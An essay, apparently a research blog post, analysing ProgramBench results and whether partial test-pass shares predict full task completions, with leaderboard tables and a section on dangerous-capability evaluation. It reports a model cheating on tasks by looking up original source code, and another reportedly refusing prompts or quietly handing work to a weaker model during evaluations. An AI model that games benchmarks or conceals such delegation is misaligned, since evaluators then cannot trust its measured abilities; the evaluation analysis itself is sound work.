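ProgramBench is a good test of the idea for code because its strict score started at zero and has since risen. Agents must rebuild 200 programs without seeing the source code. The programs range from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite, with a median of 8,635 lines of code.

Yang and colleagues used an AI agent to write the tests. The agent ran each original program on many inputs and recorded its behavior, including the printed output and any files it created. A rebuilt program passes a test if it behaves the same way. There are 248,853 hidden tests, with a median of 770 per task.

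In the first results, from May 2026, none of the nine models passed every test on any task. Yang and colleagues therefore also reported the share of tasks each model "almost resolved", meaning it passed at least 95% of the tests. That share was 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for the other six models.

So the 95% threshold still left most of the models with tied scores. Like a score that requires every test to pass, it gives no credit below the cutoff, so a model that improved from 60% to 94% on every task would still get zero. The number of failures it allows also depends on the size of the test suite. A program can count as almost resolved with up to 11 failed tests on the smallest suite and up to 732 on the largest.

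The share of tests passed has no such threshold. Across the nine models, 207 of the 1,800 attempts passed at least 75% of their tests, and these came from 88 different tasks. When Yang and colleagues made the agents use a different programming language from the original program's, the share fell for the two Opus models but rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models. None of those GPT models had a task above the 95% threshold in the main results, so a strict score would have been a very poor way to detect their improvement.

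Yang and colleagues warn that the share is "only meaningful for relative comparisons between models" and doesn't reliably match the percentage of a program's functions that work. This is probably partly because the agent that wrote the tests kept adding them for lines of code that no earlier test had run, so a feature with a lot of code would tend to get a lot of tests, whether or not people use it much. A copy of FFmpeg could in principle pass a good number of tests by printing every help page and error message correctly, and still be unable to convert a video.

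### Which task and which model came first?

The strict score stayed at zero for only about a week. On 12 May, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task, cmatrix, a program that fills a terminal window with falling characters. GPT-5.5 solved it at two settings for how long the model reasons, "high" and "xhigh". One solution was in C and the other in Python, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the result.

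The day after, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed GPT-5.5 on the xhigh setting with 0.5% of tasks resolved (1 task) and 13.5% almost resolved (27 tasks). GPT-5.5 was the first model to complete a task, and it also had far more tasks almost resolved than the previous leader, Opus 4.7, which had 6.

The share would also have identified the right task. Two days before the announcement, *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026), a personal blog post, reported that Opus 4.7 passed 95% of the tests on cmatrix. The blogger's own attempts with DeepSeek models passed between 81% and 99%.

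This is encouraging, but anyone could have guessed, without running a model, that cmatrix would come first. In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Yang describes it as one of the easiest tasks, based on the amount of code and the number of outside libraries the program needs. The blogger had also picked two other programs on which most models did well, bedtools2 and doxygen, and neither came first.

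The launch results would have put Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 in the wrong order for later full passes. At launch, Opus 4.7 had the most almost-resolved tasks and GPT-5.4 had none. But the *ProgramBench* page (2026) from Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, lists one full pass each for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (high setting), and none for Opus 4.7.

One task out of 200 could easily be luck, though. GPT-5.4 also probably did a lot more work per task in Vals AI's results, where it cost an average of $2.27 per task, compared with $0.33 in the original results. On the xhigh setting, which should make it reason for longer still, it has no full passes.

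### From one full pass to 37

By 12 October 2026, the best model on Vals AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5, had passed every test on 37 of the 200 tasks, but 33 of the 64 entries still had no full passes. The table shows the five models with the highest average share of tests passed. The last column, calculated from the others, is the average share on the tasks the model didn't complete.

| Model | Average share | Tasks with at least 95% | Full passes | Average share on the other tasks |
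|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.0% | 130 | 37 | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.4% | 100 | 11 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85.3% | 92 | 6 | 85% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.7% | 82 | 5 | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.7% | 107 | 14 | 81% |

The average share of tests passed is a poor guide to full passes here. Fable 5.1 has the lowest average share of the five models in the table but the second-highest number of full passes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 13 full passes, more than Astra, but its average share is too low for the table. Opus 5.5's average share is only 1.6 percentage points higher than Astra's, but it completed more than three times as many tasks.

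The last column is even less useful. In their failed attempts, Opus 5.5 and Sol pass about the same share of tests, so you couldn't tell from those attempts that one model completes six times as many tasks as the other.

The number of tasks with at least 95% does much better. It puts these five models in exactly the same order as their full passes. Four older models fit the pattern as well:

| Model | Tasks with at least 95% | Full passes | At least 95% but not complete |
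|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 27 | 1 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 | 2 | 29 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66 | 4 | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82 | 5 | 77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92 | 6 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 11 | 89 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 107 | 14 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 130 | 37 | 93 |

Some of this agreement is automatic, because a completed task also counts as passing at least 95% of its tests. The last column excludes completed tasks, and the order still holds except for a tie at the top. This is fairly good evidence, though not proof, that near misses come before full passes on this benchmark. The figures for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 come from the benchmark's own results in May, while the rest come from Vals AI. The selection of models is also informal, limited to those with both numbers available.

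There is also some doubt about which model produced the Fable 5 figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that when outside organisations tested Fable 5, it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Its chart shows a 100% rate of such fallbacks on ProgramBench. Vals AI found more than twice as many almost-resolved tasks for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 probably didn't do all the work there, but it may have done some.

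The step from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 is a good example of what Schaeffer and colleagues describe. The number of almost-resolved tasks rose by about a fifth, from 107 to 130, while full passes rose from 14 to 37. Opus 5.5 therefore looks like a sudden leap if you count only full passes. Still, I wouldn't call the leap an illusion. The two models have the same number of unfinished near misses, but Opus 5.5 completes many more programs, which is what matters to someone who needs a program that works in every tested case.

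At launch, Yang and colleagues found that mostly the same tasks were hard for different models. The models did well on small tools such as the file browser nnn and the search tool fzf, and badly on FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. If the share of tests passed predicts later full passes, the tasks that Opus 5.5 completed should mostly be ones with high shares in May.

It should be possible to check this, because AIMS lists scores for each task from 12 models. A researcher could rank the tasks by their average share in May and see where the 37 completed ones fall, then repeat the exercise with the tasks ranked by lines of code. If the amount of code predicts the completed tasks just as well, the shares add nothing. (Vals AI's page also has a sentence saying that thirteen tasks have been solved by at least one model. This can't be right if Opus 5.5 alone solved 37, so the sentence is probably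 out of date.)

### Do gains in the share turn into full passes elsewhere?

In Lewis's comparison of agent configurations on FeatureBench, the second configuration nearly doubled the average fail-to-pass fraction but completed only one more task. It's hard to tell from that result alone whether it was closer to solving more tasks or just passing more easy tests.

Lewis's results on SWE-bench Verified slightly support the idea that the gain on FeatureBench was real and that the tasks were too hard for it to produce full passes. The agent completed far more tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and a change of configuration clearly raised both scores. But the tasks are different, and many SWE-bench tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so the two scores must move together on those.

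If a benchmark continues to show no full passes, evaluators can add easier tasks of the same kind and see whether full passes rise on those. If they do, and the share of tests passed rises on the hard tasks, the model is much more likely to have improved at the whole job.

### Why the share can't say when full passes will come

The median ProgramBench suite has 770 tests, so a program that passes 95% of them fails about 38. Those failures could come from one fault or from dozens, so the next model might complete the task or still be far from it.

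The same uncertainty applies to a forecast for a whole benchmark. If all 770 tests were independent, a model would need about a 99.9% chance of passing each one to have an even chance of passing them all. If the tests fell into ten independent blocks, and all the tests in a block passed or failed together, about 93% would be enough. A forecaster who sees the share reach 93% needs to know which tests fail together to tell whether full passes are already common or still a long way off.

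The relationship between average share and full passes in an earlier model can fail to predict a later model's full passes. Sol's average share of 85.3% and its six full passes are what we would expect if every suite had about 22 independent tests, since 0.853²² is about 3%. (The 22 reflects both the overlap between tests and the large differences in difficulty between tasks, so it isn't a count of actual tests.) If we assume the same number for Opus 5.5, its average share of 87.0% predicts about 9 full passes, but it had 37. Its results correspond to about 12 independent tests per suite, which can't be worked out from its average share alone.

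In the interview with Snorkel AI, Yang said a model might take a year or a year and a half to complete 80% of the tasks, and he expected a long tail of very hard ones. Five months after launch, the best model had completed 18.5% of the tasks and almost resolved 65%. Neither number makes it clear whether he will be right.

To make better forecasts, researchers would need the result of every test and some idea of what causes the failures. They could count the separate faults in each failing program, or give the program to a model and count the repairs needed to pass the full suite. A task whose program has one fault left is a much better candidate for the next full pass than one whose program has twenty, whatever share of the tests each program passes.

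### Using the share as a warning of dangerous abilities

If abilities can appear without warning, a larger model might acquire a dangerous one before anybody is ready for it. Schaeffer and colleagues mention this as one reason people care about sudden gains. An evaluator with this worry might build a set of coding tasks, such as writing software that breaks into a protected computer, and track the share of tests passed in the hope of getting early warning of the ability.

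The obvious risk is a false alarm. Most of the tests might check preliminary work, such as scanning a network or reading a file format, and a model could pass nearly all of those without managing to break in. If an evaluator had set an alarm at an average share of 80% on ProgramBench, Gemini 4 Argon would have set it off while fully passing only 2.5% of the tasks. Cheating can also cause false alarms. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access, a panel of AI judges flagged Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so correcting the scores afterward would be hard.

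Missed alarms are more worrying. A model might write an attack program that is correct except for one error that stops it from starting. Its share stays at 0 until a slightly better model, or a person, fixes that error and the whole program works. This is plausible, since nearly all the FeatureLoop runs that failed because of build or runtime errors earned no partial credit. An ability could also be missed because, as the results from Du and colleagues suggest, even a smooth score may not move until the ability has started to appear.

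An evaluator who waits for full passes can also miss a dangerous model. A program that copies FFmpeg has to handle many formats, but an attacker may need only one method to work against one target. If the suite covers ten kinds of attack and the model has mastered one, it might pass 10% of the tests and get a strict score of 0, but it is already dangerous. The attacker can also try hundreds of times and keep the best result, so an evaluator who runs only one attempt per task can't rule out much.

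Safeguards make this even harder. If a model hands some of its work to a weaker one, as Fable 5 reportedly did, the evaluator may be measuring the weaker model. Someone who gets around the safeguards would then have access to abilities the test never measured.

For these reasons, I think an evaluator should look more closely when the share rises, and shouldn't be reassured when it stays flat. The evaluator could give the model many more attempts, fix trivial errors in its programs by hand and rerun the tests, and separately test the few steps that would cause harm.
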